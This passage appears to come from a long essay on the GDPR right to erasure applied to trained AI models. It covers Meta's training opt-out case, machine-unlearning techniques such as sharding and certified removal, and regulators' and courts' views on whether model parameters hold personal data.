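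On 12 May the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction to stop the training. It argued that Meta had no suitable legal basis under the GDPR and was also breaking the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large platforms. According to press reports cited by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Hamburg regulator opened urgent proceedings to keep German users' data out of the training for at least three more months. The court rejected the association's application on 23 May, four days before training began. After a preliminary review, it found no breach of either law (Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*). The judgment is final, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025).

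The court decided a hard question in eleven days, in proceedings designed for speed, so its ruling carries less authority than one made after a full trial. It may still have settled the matter in practice, because if another court later found that Meta had lacked a legal basis, the posts would already have shaped the model. An official Icelandic notice on Island.is had warned users that unless they objected by the end of May, their content might be added to the training data and be impossible to remove. RPTU's *Missed the meta AI deadline?* reports the consumer association's advice that a later objection covers only what a person posts from then on.

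### Defaults, bystanders and second thoughts

No regulator or company seems to have published how many people objected to Meta's plan. The closest available evidence is a survey by noyb, which was fighting Meta at the time and had a strong incentive to publicise results unfavourable to the company. It found that only 7% of users wanted Meta to use their data for AI, 27% had never heard of the plan, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email about it. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% remembered the email. noyb calculates that 68.5 million people never found out about the plan, but 27% of the 274 million users it counts is about 74 million.

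The default decided the matter for many users. Even if everyone who wanted to take part was among those who had not heard of the plan, a fifth of all users would still have neither known about it nor wanted it. Many people also ignore a settings notice without having decided anything, and their silence counts as permission. This weakens the usual defence that the company sent the notices and people were free to act on them, although 73% had heard of the plan from one source or another.

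Asking for consent would reverse the default, and companies fear that it would leave them with too little data. If all of the 7% signed up, Meta would have about 19 million contributors, more than ten times as many as Google's 2019 keyboard model had. Fewer people would probably sign up than tell a pollster they approve. Those who did would also differ from other users, since noyb found men more willing than women. A chatbot also needs more varied text than a keyboard does. Still, with 19 million potential contributors, it is hard to assume that a model built on consent would have too little data.

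Bystanders are harder to protect, because better notices would not help them. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), Meta's opt-out covers only what a user has published herself. If her brother posts a photograph of her with a caption about her divorce, his choice decides whether Meta trains on it. The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner suggests that she ask him to object or to delete the post, so she still depends on him. Filters help only if they identify her. The Irish regulator's approach to private messages, excluding them all, does protect bystanders, but doing the same for public posts would remove most of the data Meta wanted.

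If people object to the use of their data after a model has been trained, their objection does not change that model. Defenders of early choice reply that the objection will count in the next model, but that is true only if the company trains each version from scratch.

CNIL accepts a version of this bargain. A company that relies on consent may warn people from the start that it will not be able to erase their data from the model. If they still agree, CNIL does not require the company to keep identifying details just so that they can withdraw later. The warning is honest, but people have to judge a risk before they can see it. In 1998 Mario Costeja González had no reason to think that anyone searching for his name twelve years later would find the auction notice. The claimant in CNIL's insurance example had not objected to being in the training data, yet CNIL still expects the developer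 to help her. In its view, then, people who don't object before training can still ask for erasure.

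## Models built so that a person's data can be taken out again

Letting people choose before training whether their data is used doesn't help those who change their minds afterwards. Many computer scientists see this as a design flaw. Engineers build databases so that rows can be deleted, and on this view a company that expects deletion requests can likewise build its model so that removing one person's data takes little computation and doesn't make the model much worse for everyone else.

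Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) begin *Making AI Forget You* with an email that one of them received from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records on half a million volunteers. UK Biobank told researchers that they could no longer use the data of some participants who had withdrawn. Deleting the rows was easy, but researchers had already trained thousands of models on the records.

### When a deletion counts as complete

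Ginart and colleagues define deletion by comparison with retraining from scratch. Because training is partly random, nobody can demand that the model after deletion match "the" retrained model number for number. The sensible demand is that it could have come out of retraining, and with the same probability. If A is the training procedure, D the dataset, x the record to delete and R the deletion procedure, then for every D and x:

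R(A(D), D, x) has the same distribution as A(D without x)

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) uses the same definition. A company cannot prove a deletion from the finished parameters, so the evidence has to come from the training procedure. The company would show a regulator its training code and logs, and the regulator would check that the keyboard user's data could not have reached the current model.

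Ginart and colleagues stress that meeting the definition of deletion does not guarantee privacy. A procedure that published the whole dataset would meet it, provided that it left out a person's data once she had asked for deletion. Everyone else's data would still be exposed. Retraining from scratch always meets the definition, so the only open problem is whether a company can get the same result with less computation.

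### From subtraction to certified removal

Some models allow a person's data to be removed exactly. Suppose a keyboard predicts the next word only by counting which words follow which. If its users have typed "see you" 100,000 times and "tomorrow" came next 30,000 times, it gives "tomorrow" a probability of 30%. One of those users typed "see you" 40 times and followed it with "tomorrow" 25 times. To delete her data, the company subtracts 40 from the first total and 25 from the second, which gives exactly the same result as recounting without her data.

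Cao and Yang generalised this trick in 2015, in the work that introduced the term machine unlearning. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), their learning algorithm uses a small number of sums computed from the data, so a deletion only requires updating those sums. This works if the sums can be chosen before training, which is not possible for a neural network because its training steps build on one another. Bourtoule and colleagues note that the resulting model can then drift without limit from the retrained one unless training takes very few steps.

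Ginart and colleagues extended exact deletion to k-means clustering, which has some of this chain-like dependence. The algorithm sorts records into k groups, averages each group, reassigns every record to the nearest average, and repeats. Removing one patient shifts an average slightly, which can push other patients into different groups and shift more averages. One of their two deletion methods rounds the averages to a grid at every step. One patient among thousands rarely moves an average enough to change its rounded value, and a program can check this using information saved during training. If no rounded value changes, the model is the same as if it had been trained without her. Otherwise, the program retrains. Across six datasets, the two methods were on average over 100 times faster than rerunning the standard algorithm and produced groups of comparable quality.

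Exact equality is hard to reach for most other models, so Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, allow a small, measured difference. They call a deletion ε-certified if, for every dataset, every record x and every set T of possible models:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(the model after removing x is in T) / P(a model retrained without x is in T) ≤ e^ε

With ε = 0 the ratio must be exactly 1, which is the same as the retraining definition. With ε = 0.1 it can range from 0.90 to 1.11. Guo and colleagues mostly used ε = 1, which allows anything from 0.37 to 2.72. An observer might start out thinking it equally likely that a company deleted a woman's record and that it never had one. With ε = 1, the observer could be at most 73% sure of either after studying the model. A looser version of the definition also lets the bound fail with a small probability δ,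 which Guo and colleagues set at one in 10,000.

Their method works on linear models such as logistic regression, where the training error forms a bowl with a single lowest point. Removing a record moves the bottom of the bowl. From the slope and curvature at the old bottom, a program can jump most of the way to the new one in a single step:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* stands for the old parameters, Δ for the deleted record's pull on them, and H for the curvature of the error on the remaining records. The update brings the parameters close to those that retraining would produce, but the remaining difference can still expose the deleted person. If a parameter is zero unless one particular person was in the data, shrinking it from 0.8 to 0.001 still reveals that she was. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random linear term to the error during the original training, large enough to hide such differences.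 The differences add up with each deletion, and once they exceed a fixed limit, the company has to retrain.

In a test on a million photographs of scenes, preparing the model for deletion lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. The prepared model could handle more than 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining, at about half a second each, compared with 124 seconds for a retraining run. The loss of accuracy affects every user from the first day, even if nobody ever withdraws their data, while each retraining run avoided saves the company only about two minutes. The deletion guarantee does not extend to the models that cost millions to train, because they are not linear.

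The photographs also passed through a large network before they reached the linear model, and that network had learned from a billion Instagram images. Guo and colleagues count those images as public data that need no removal, though the people who posted them might disagree.

Some people's data is also harder to remove than others'. Guo and colleagues ranked handwritten digits by how far deleting each one moved the model's parameters. Oddly shaped digits ranked highest and typical ones lowest. Deleting an unusual record uses up more of the allowance, so a company that pays for each deletion pays most to remove the most unusual people's data.

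Later work reduced the computation needed for this kind of deletion but did not extend it to large neural networks. *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (Izzo, Smart and colleagues, 2021) gives an approximate update for linear and logistic models. The computation it needs at the time of a request does not depend on how many people are in the dataset. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) shows how to handle an endless stream of requests without each one needing more computation than the last. Some of its methods do this by keeping a secret internal version of the model, which may still carry traces of deleted people, and publishing only a noisy copy, so the guarantee covers only what outsiders see. Someone who wants the company itself to forget her would need a stricter guarantee, which Neel and colleagues call perfect unlearning and could achieve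 only for a narrower class of models.

### Splitting the data into shards

Bourtoule and colleagues took a blunter approach that works for any kind of model, including neural networks. They limit how far each person's data can travel. Their method, SISA (for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), goes like this:

1. Split the training data at random into S parts, called shards, with each record in only one of them.
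2. Train a separate model on each shard, and never let the models exchange updates.
3. Within each shard, add the data in slices, and save a copy of the parameters before each new slice.
4. To make a prediction, run all S models and combine their answers, by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities.
5. When someone asks for deletion, find the shard and slice that hold her data, return to the last copy saved before that slice, and train onward without her.

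The other models were not trained on her data, so they can stay as they are. With 20 shards, one request means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data, which takes about 5% of the computation of a full run. The saved copies reduce this further, but Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that slicing speeds up an average deletion by at most 1.5 times if total training time stays the same. With 50 slices, the 5% would fall to about 3.4%.

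The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate, because they land in different shards. If K people ask at once and their data are scattered at random, the expected number of affected shards is S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K). For S = 20:

| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

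Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit at about three requests per shard, beyond which the company might as well retrain everything.

The keyboard company in the earlier example gets about 41 requests a day. If it handled each one on arrival, it would do the equivalent of about two full training runs every day (41 times 5%). If it collected them until evening, it would retrain an average of 17 to 18 of its 20 shards every night. Retraining the whole model four times a year would cost far less, and the legal deadline allows it. Shards would still let the company answer requests within a day or so instead of within three months. To keep the nightly cost at 5% of a full run, it would need about 800 shards with fewer than 2,000 people in each.

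Bourtoule and colleagues expect far fewer deletion requests. They cite Google's experience with the right to be forgotten, which suggests about one request per million items of data. At that rate, 20 shards would be plenty. But requests to remove search results may be a poor guide to how many people would use a delete button in a keyboard app. Making deletion easier brings more requests, which reduces what a company gains from sharding.

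The company also has to split the data by person. If it scattered a user's 400 sentences at random over 20 shards, her deletion request would affect all 20. This requires knowing who typed each sentence, which conflicts with the practice of stripping identities from typing data. Splitting by person also doesn't isolate sentences that other people typed about her, which may be in any shard.

If a company knew who was likely to ask for their data to be removed, it could put those people's data in a few small shards and would seldom need to retrain the others. Bourtoule and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy little or not at all on simple tasks. They also warn that people whom a model treats unfairly have more reason to withdraw, so grouping their data together could make the model's predictions about them even worse.

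### What the shards cost in accuracy

Each of the 20 models learns from a twentieth of the data, and voting recovers only part of the accuracy this loses. How much it recovers depends on the amount of data available. Bourtoule and colleagues compared 20 shards of 50 slices each with ordinary training on three tasks: sorting shoppers by their purchases, reading house numbers in street photographs, and recognising a thousand kinds of object in ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million pictures.

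| Task | Examples per category in each shard | Requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | about 6,250 | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| House numbers | about 3,000 | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| ImageNet | about 64 | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The ImageNet figure counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. The ordinary model scored about 93% on this test. Losing 19 points is far too much for saving about a quarter of the computing. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes recovered about four points. Even on the easy tasks, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by more than five points, which rules out the 800 that the keyboard company would need.

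These numbers help make concrete the idea that retraining costs should excuse a company only if no reasonable design would have avoided them. A shop that sorts customers by their purchases and gets a few deletion requests at a time would struggle to justify not using shards. A company whose model has to recognise many rare things could cite the ImageNet results in its defence.

Bourtoule and colleagues narrowed the accuracy gap by starting from a network already trained on ImageNet and sharding only the data for a new image task with 100 categories. With ten shards, accuracy fell by about four percentage points on the model's first guess and by less than one on its top five guesses. The result is encouraging because many companies already build models from pretrained networks. But the models for all ten shards start from the same network, and this method can't remove an ImageNet picture from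 it.

Sharding also requires running several models instead of one. Twenty copies of the 2019 Gboard model would have 28 million parameters in total, and a phone would have to run all of them to suggest a word. Google could train one small model to imitate the twenty, but that would mix everybody's data together again, and Google would have to retrain the small model after every deletion.

Sharding's guarantee of exact deletion assumes that people's deletion requests don't depend on what the model does. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) confirms the guarantee under this assumption, but shows that it needs to be modified when people react to the model. Such reactions are realistic. In CNIL's insurance example, the claimant asked for help because the model had revealed her settlement. The proposed fix is to draw the shards independently of one another, instead of assigning each record to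 a single shard.

The other weakness arises when someone can compare the models from before and after a deletion. Neel and colleagues describe an attack by Chen and others that uses the difference between two sharded models to work out that a particular person's data was in the earlier one. A keyboard user who asked for deletion could then be easier to identify than if she had not asked. Neel and colleagues protect her by adding fresh random noise at each deletion, but their proofs cover only models whose error function is convex (bowl-shaped).

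### Parts that an owner can withdraw

Several newer designs make only part of the model erasable. They leave a large shared part unchanged and confine the data that people may want removed to smaller parts attached to it.

FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, lets organisations withdraw their data after training. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on public web text. Each data owner then takes a copy, freezes the public part and trains an extra module, called an expert, on its own data, which never leave its premises. A small component called a router decides which experts process each fragment of text. The router has a separate row for each expert, so the developers can assemble the modules without training them together. They can withdraw an owner's data by removing its module and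 row, without retraining.

Shi and colleagues acted as the data owners themselves, using collections of mathematics, computer code and educational text. Over 24 tasks, the public model alone scored 36.9 on average and FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A similar model trained on all the same data at once scored 51.5 but needed about twice the computation. The separable design therefore kept roughly three-quarters of the improvement that the extra data could give, a far better result than sharding gave on ImageNet. In a larger version with seven owners, removing the news module made the model worse at writing news but barely changed its performance on unrelated tasks.

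The design is better suited to removing a publisher's data when its licence expires than to removing one person's data. Each module was trained on 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and if one patient asks a hospital to remove her data, the hospital has to retrain its module. It might be able to shard the module's data, with the usual loss of accuracy. The public part, trained on a trillion tokens of web text, is never removed, although it probably contains data from more people than all the modules together.

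Shi and colleagues got their best score by tuning the router at the end on public text chosen to resemble each owner's data, so removal is not quite complete. After an owner leaves, their data still has a very slight influence on the router's remaining rows. An operator who wants a strict guarantee can skip this tuning, which lowers the score only from 47.8 to 46.7.

### Forgetting by deleting a key

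Ginart and colleagues noticed that deletion is trivial for models that do no training. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps all its examples and labels a new picture by looking up the most similar ones, so deleting an example removes it from the model. In *Models Designed to Forget*, Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) try to combine this easy deletion with the accuracy of a neural network. Their image classifier, MUNKEY, has an ordinary network and an external memory with one entry for every training image. Each entry has a key, which a separate frozen network computes from the image, and a short list of numbers that the classifier adjusts during training to capture what is specific to that image. To classify a new picture, the program finds the closest keys, passes their entries to the network along with the picture, and averages the results. During training, the program randomly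 hides either the image or the memory entry so that the network learns to use both.

Deleting an image from MUNKEY means deleting its key and entry, which takes practically no time. Existing methods that adjust a trained model took between 106 and 1,941 seconds on one of the test sets. After Laguna and colleagues removed a random tenth of the training images, MUNKEY scored 92.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, compared with 92.4% for the same design retrained without those images. On pictures of skin diseases, MUNKEY scored 81.1% and the retrained model 81.3%.

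Those figures show that the deletion did not harm the model's performance, but the deleted images may still influence the model because they helped to set the network's parameters, which deletion does not change. Laguna and colleagues hope that the details peculiar to each image are stored in the memory rather than in the network. They tested this with a program that tries to guess which images were in the training data, and it did about as well on the deleted images as it did with a retrained model. They describe this result as evidence, not a formal guarantee, so the method does not meet the retraining definition even if it works in practice.

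A plain nearest-neighbour lookup in the same experiments scored 91.1% on the everyday photographs, a point and a half below MUNKEY, and it needs no trained parameters beyond those of the frozen network. On the skin pictures it fell further behind, with 74.6%. The simplest erasable design may therefore be enough where a good general-purpose network already exists, as long as nobody needs to remove anything from that network.

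### Assistants with an erasable memory

A user may mention a diagnosis or a salary to a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations, and later want only that forgotten. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn that this may not be easy, even though the chatbot has not been trained on the remark. Deleting a stored item does not show that its influence has gone from everything the system derived from it.

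Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, tested this on Gemma 3, an open language model from Google. Such a model stores numerical notes on each word of a conversation, and the notes on each word depend on the words before it. Ramesh left the model's trained parameters unchanged and added a gate that controls which older notes the model can use. He also added a record of which exchange each note belongs to. To forget an exchange, the program excludes that exchange's notes and recalculates the gate for the rest.

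In one test conversation, the user says that a bank has approved a mortgage of $350,000 and later corrects this to $400,000. Ramesh deletes the correction and asks for the amount. The assistant with the edited memory answers $350,000, as does one that has reread the conversation without the correction. An assistant that still has the correction but is instructed to forget it answers $400,000. Over 96 such histories, the assistant with the edited memory gave the deleted answer 15 times, the one that reread the conversation 13 times, and the one instructed to forget 54 times. Rereading does not prevent every disclosure because the rest of the conversation, or the model's general knowledge, sometimes supports the same answer.

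The gate made the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 1.9% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. The same settings made a smaller version 3.7% worse and a 12-billion-parameter version 11.7% worse, so it is unclear whether the method would suit the much larger models in everyday use. Deletion also left some trace. In the larger of two tests, a program that examined each deleted record separately did better than chance, for all 16 records, at telling an edited memory from one that had never held the record. This is probably because later notes had already absorbed something from the deleted exchange.

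Rereading the conversation avoids that problem, and in Ramesh's timings it was also much faster. The unmodified Gemma reread the shortened text in 0.7 seconds, while updating the erasable memory took 25 seconds. A better implementation could narrow the gap, because the test version recalculated parts of the memory that the deletion had not affected. For conversations of this length, though, rereading is both exact and faster, so a company has little reason to prefer an approximate edit.

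Neither method finds copies by itself. If the assistant repeated the $400,000 in a later summary, someone has to identify that message and delete it too. Server logs have to be handled separately. Neither method changes Gemma's trained parameters, so if Google trained the model on a web page containing the same fact about the user, the assistant might still be able to repeat it after she had deleted every conversation.

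## Whether a trained model still holds a person's data

Article 17 only requires a company to erase personal data. After the keyboard company deletes a user's 400 sentences from its dataset, it has to do more only if the model's parameters also count as personal data about her. If they don't, the cost of retraining is irrelevant, because the model contains none of her personal data.

### The Hamburg argument

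The fullest defence of the view that a trained language model holds no personal data is the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). Before training, a program cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. A typical program cuts the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that it often follows "Mü" with "ller" in some contexts and with "he" in others, to make "Mühe", the German for effort. The model has no entry for Mia Müller. If a chatbot writes that she lied, it has put the sentence together token by token, and it could have done so even if nobody had ever written it.

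The legal part of the argument relies on judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. All three point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. The commissioner thinks a token does not, and neither does a number expressing how often fragments of language occur together. The commissioner also rejects a comparison with encryption, because a key can restore an encrypted file completely but no key can turn a model back into its training data. The Danish data-protection authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by comparing a model to a statistical report.

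Researchers have nonetheless got models to reproduce training data, including information about people. The commissioner replies that a match can be a coincidence, and that ruling this out requires the original training data, which few outsiders have. The court counts a means of identifying someone only if it is legal and takes no disproportionate effort. One research team spent only $200 on queries, but it made 25 million of them and had to compare the results with nine terabytes of text. Breaking through a developer's safeguards may be illegal in Germany.

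On this view, people can ask a company to correct or erase their data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but they have no such rights over the model itself. A business may also keep using a model that someone else trained unlawfully. Developers must still obey the GDPR during training, and the regulator can take action against a developer that does not.

This describes the keyboard model fairly well. Knowing that "tomorrow" often follows "see you" reveals nothing about any of the 1.5 million people whose typing trained the model. But the argument about fragments would also imply that a text file holds no personal data, since it consists of letters and no single letter relates to Mia Müller. The information is in the order of the letters, and a model's parameters can fix an order closely enough to reproduce a whole passage. The encryption argument has a similar gap, because someone looking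 for one patient's diagnosis does not need the rest of the dataset. The argument about effort is sounder, but it depends on how difficult extraction is at the time.

### A model as a file with the names removed

Veale, Binns and Edwards argued in *Algorithms that remember* (2018) that some models are probably personal data. They compared a model to pseudonymised records, which remain personal data under the GDPR because someone with the right additional information can work out whose they are. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, and an insurer has a list of some of the same patients. If the insurer can combine its list with the model to recover details from the hospital's records, the model is like the pseudonymised records and the list is the additional information. The Court of Justice accepted in *Breyer*, a 2016 case about IP addresses, that data can be personal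 even when someone else holds the additional information.

Researchers had already achieved such recovery, called model inversion. One team inferred patients' genetic markers from some demographic details and a model that chooses doses of a common anticoagulant. Another rebuilt faces from a face-recognition system well enough for skilled workers to pick the right person from a line-up 95% of the time. A different technique, membership inference, reveals only whether someone was in the training data, but that can be enough to harm them. If a model was trained only on people with dementia, anyone who learns that a man's records were used to train it also learns his diagnosis.

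Veale and colleagues did not claim that every model is personal data, and they had doubts about their own argument. They knew of no such attacks outside research. They also called it "disconnected and arbitrary" to make people's rights depend on a security flaw, since someone might want to be removed from a secure model as much as from a leaky one. They wondered whether one contributor's objection could stop anyone from using the model, which they thought would probably be disproportionate.

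The anticoagulant result can also be read another way. A model that has correctly learned how genes affect the dose lets a doctor guess the genes of patients who never contributed data. Deleting one contributor's record would hardly change that guess. The law on erasure therefore needs a way to separate what a model learned about people in general from what it retained about one person.

### How researchers measure memorisation

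Memorisation is the name for the second of these. A model has memorised an example to the extent that having it in the training data changes what the model does with it. The survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, gives the formal version, which the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman introduced for models that attach a label y to an input x:

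mem(x, y) = P(a model trained with the example answers y) − P(a model trained without it answers y)

If models recognise an oddly shaped handwritten 7 after 95% of training runs that included it and 20% of runs that did not, its score is the difference, 0.75. An ordinary 7 scores close to zero, because models can learn to recognise it from the other sevens. Rare examples tend to score highest, and keeping them can make a model more accurate on other rare cases. The score and the retraining definition of deletion both compare training with and without an example, so the score also indicates how much erasing that example could change the model.

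Nobody can calculate this score exactly for a large model, because it would mean retraining without each example in turn. Researchers use substitutes that take less computation, such as a tally, kept during a single training run, of how often the model gets each example right. According to Li and colleagues, this tally correlates at 0.85 with a measure that needs many training runs.

Developers of language models often insert invented strings, such as a made-up identity number, into the training text and then test whether the finished model reproduces them. Since the string exists nowhere else, a model that reproduces it is very unlikely to have guessed it. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on how the testers design the strings and prompts, and that only a developer who controls the training data can run the test.

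Outsiders can run membership tests, which look for signs that a model was trained on a given text, such as unusually confident predictions of it. These tests are more useful as a warning than as proof. Zhang, Das and colleagues argued in 2024 that such a test cannot show that a model was trained on someone's data, because nobody knows how the same model would have scored the text if it had not been trained on it.

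### How much models keep

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that language models generate a passage that occurs ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often, on average, as one that occurs once. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that larger models reproduce more of their training data, and estimated that a model with 6 billion parameters had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

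However, *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit on what GPT-type models can hold at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The 2019 Gboard model was a different kind of network, so this figure is only a rough guide to its capacity. At that rate, its 1.4 million parameters would hold about 5 million bits, or 3.4 bits for each of its 1.5 million contributors, which is less than the 4.7 bits needed for a single letter of the alphabet. The Hamburg commissioner is therefore right about the average contributor.

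The average is a poor guide to how much a model holds about any one person, though. Five million bits is also enough for some 600,000 characters of plain text, about as much as a novel. A model need not share that space out equally, and large models don't. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* that the largest models they tested had not memorised most books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely.

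Both rare and repeated material are at risk. A sentence that appears on a thousand websites has a memorisation score near zero under Feldman's definition, because removing one copy leaves 999, yet a model may recite it perfectly. A strange sentence that appears once may have a high score and still be hard to extract. If a person wants repeated material erased, deleting the copy she knows about achieves nothing until the company finds the others. One deletion would be enough for a sentence that appears once, but she may never find out that she needs it.

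### The European test

The EDPB settled part of the legal dispute in *Opinion 28/2024* (December 2024), which the Irish regulator had requested. The opinion rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Training data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. This contradicts the Hamburg argument, but the opinion leaves regulators to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

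The board treats a model as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set from the model itself, or obtain it by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident. It sets no numerical threshold. The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the data, so the keyboard model's 3.4 bits per person would not show that it is anonymous if it reproduced one user's address. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and available technology.

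The same model can therefore pass in one setting and fail in another. Regulators may demand less testing of a model that only a hospital's own staff can use than of one that anybody can download. Five months earlier, the law firm VISCHER had proposed something similar in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), where whether a model holds personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who sees the results. The EDPB also counts a model as personal data, without further inquiry, if it is meant to supply such data, such as a model that imitates a particular person's voice.

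A company that claims its model holds no personal data has to prove it. Regulators can ask for its test results, its records of how it selected and filtered the data, and the ratio of training data to parameters, on which the Gboard model would do well. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the test covered. If regulators cannot confirm that the company took effective measures, they may conclude that it has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

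A regulator that finds a model was trained unlawfully can order the company to erase part of the dataset or, if that is impossible and the order is proportionate, the whole dataset, the model, or both. It may consider whether retraining would be enough. But the EDPB, like the Hamburg data protection authority, accepts that if the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. This gives developers a strong reason to make their models anonymous. Models trained with differential privacy are the most likely to qualify.

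National regulators are supposed to take the utmost account of the opinion, but they disagreed before it was issued, and the details remain open. In October 2024, the regulator in the German state of Baden-Württemberg took a different position from Hamburg's, noting that a person may be identifiable from the numbers that encode data (A&O Shearman, *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*). Germany's federal regulator was still asking for views on personal data in models in the summer of 2025 (BfDI, *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025)).

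### California's law and the copyright cases

California legislators addressed the question in Assembly Bill 1008, which took effect in January 2025 and added "abstract digital formats" to the state's definition of personal information. One version of the bill, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, gave "the model weights of artificial neural networks" as an example of such a format. The enacted version refers instead to AI systems "capable of outputting personal information".

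The change matters because a system includes the filters around a model. A company could argue that the law does not cover a model's parameters because its chatbot cannot output anyone's address, even though the parameters would yield one. Francis, Do and Gray note in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that the law introduces ambiguities for language models. In a 2024 coalition letter, the technology trade association CCIA called it "inaccurate and misleading" to list AI systems as a format of personal data at all, and complained that the bill did not define AI systems.

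Courts have examined what a model contains more closely, but mostly in copyright cases. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians in Germany. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of lyrics by nine well-known German authors in answer to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The judges regarded memorisation inside the model as copying in its own right, separate from the output (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, 2025). The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that they considered it irrelevant that the model stores probability values instead of a plain copy. The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany.

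The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in 2026. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which count as copies even though they discard part of the original. This comparison counters the Hamburg commissioner's point about encryption, since no key fully restores an MP3 either. A British court had earlier taken the opposite view of a model in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

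The EU's top court may not resolve the disagreement soon. In November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, the first generative-AI copyright case to reach the court. Szpunar (2026) takes the provisional view that training involves acts of copying, but he advises the court not to answer the questions about training because nothing shows that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles. Two more cases are pending, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026).

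Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. They consider this test unsatisfying as policy. The test closely resembles the EDPB's and has the weakness that bothered Veale and colleagues, because a model's legal status would change whenever extraction got easier or harder.

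These cases undermine the claim that statistics can never amount to storage, but they help the keyboard user less than they seem to. Famous lyrics appear all over the web, so models memorize them, and GEMA knew exactly which words to look for. A private person's sentence may have appeared only once, and she may not remember typing it. The Munich court also dismissed the only claim in the OpenAI case based on personal rights, which concerned altered lyrics that ChatGPT had attributed to the wrong people.

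### Finding one person in the parameters

CNIL accepts that large language models trained on public sources are generally not anonymous, so people's rights extend to the models themselves. It also accepts that a developer usually cannot find a particular person's data in such a model. Methods for tracing one person's contribution are still at the research stage. A developer who cannot find the data may invoke Article 11 of the GDPR, which covers organisations that cannot identify the people in their data.

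CNIL says that a developer may ask a person for prompts that she believes show the model has memorised her data. She might give it the start of an article about herself and see whether it supplies the rest. A correct answer may not prove memorisation, because the model may have guessed from other data or the chatbot may have looked the fact up on the web. CNIL recommends that developers also prepare their own test prompts and, if they can neither confirm nor rule out memorisation, tell her that the model may have retained her data.

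This procedure suits a politician who wants to correct a chatbot's account of her career, but not a patient who fears that a model retains her diagnosis, because she would have to type the diagnosis, or something close to it, into a product of the company she wants to forget it. If the model doesn't return the diagnosis, she learns only that one prompt failed to extract it.

Better testing by the company would not fully solve this. Planted records show how much a model leaks overall, but not whether it still holds her data. Grasshoff and colleagues add that probing a model for one person's data may expose somebody else's. They read Article 11 as forbidding companies to process extra information just to identify someone, though the article only frees companies from any obligation to do so. They also warn that it could become "a dangerous loophole" if regulators interpret it broadly.

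Under European rules, a developer that claims its whole model is anonymous must show that nobody's data can be obtained from it, while a person who asks for erasure may have to show that her own data can be obtained. A developer can therefore concede that its model contains personal data and still refuse nearly everyone who asks, because they cannot prove that the data are theirs. The right would then mainly help people who already appear in the model's output.

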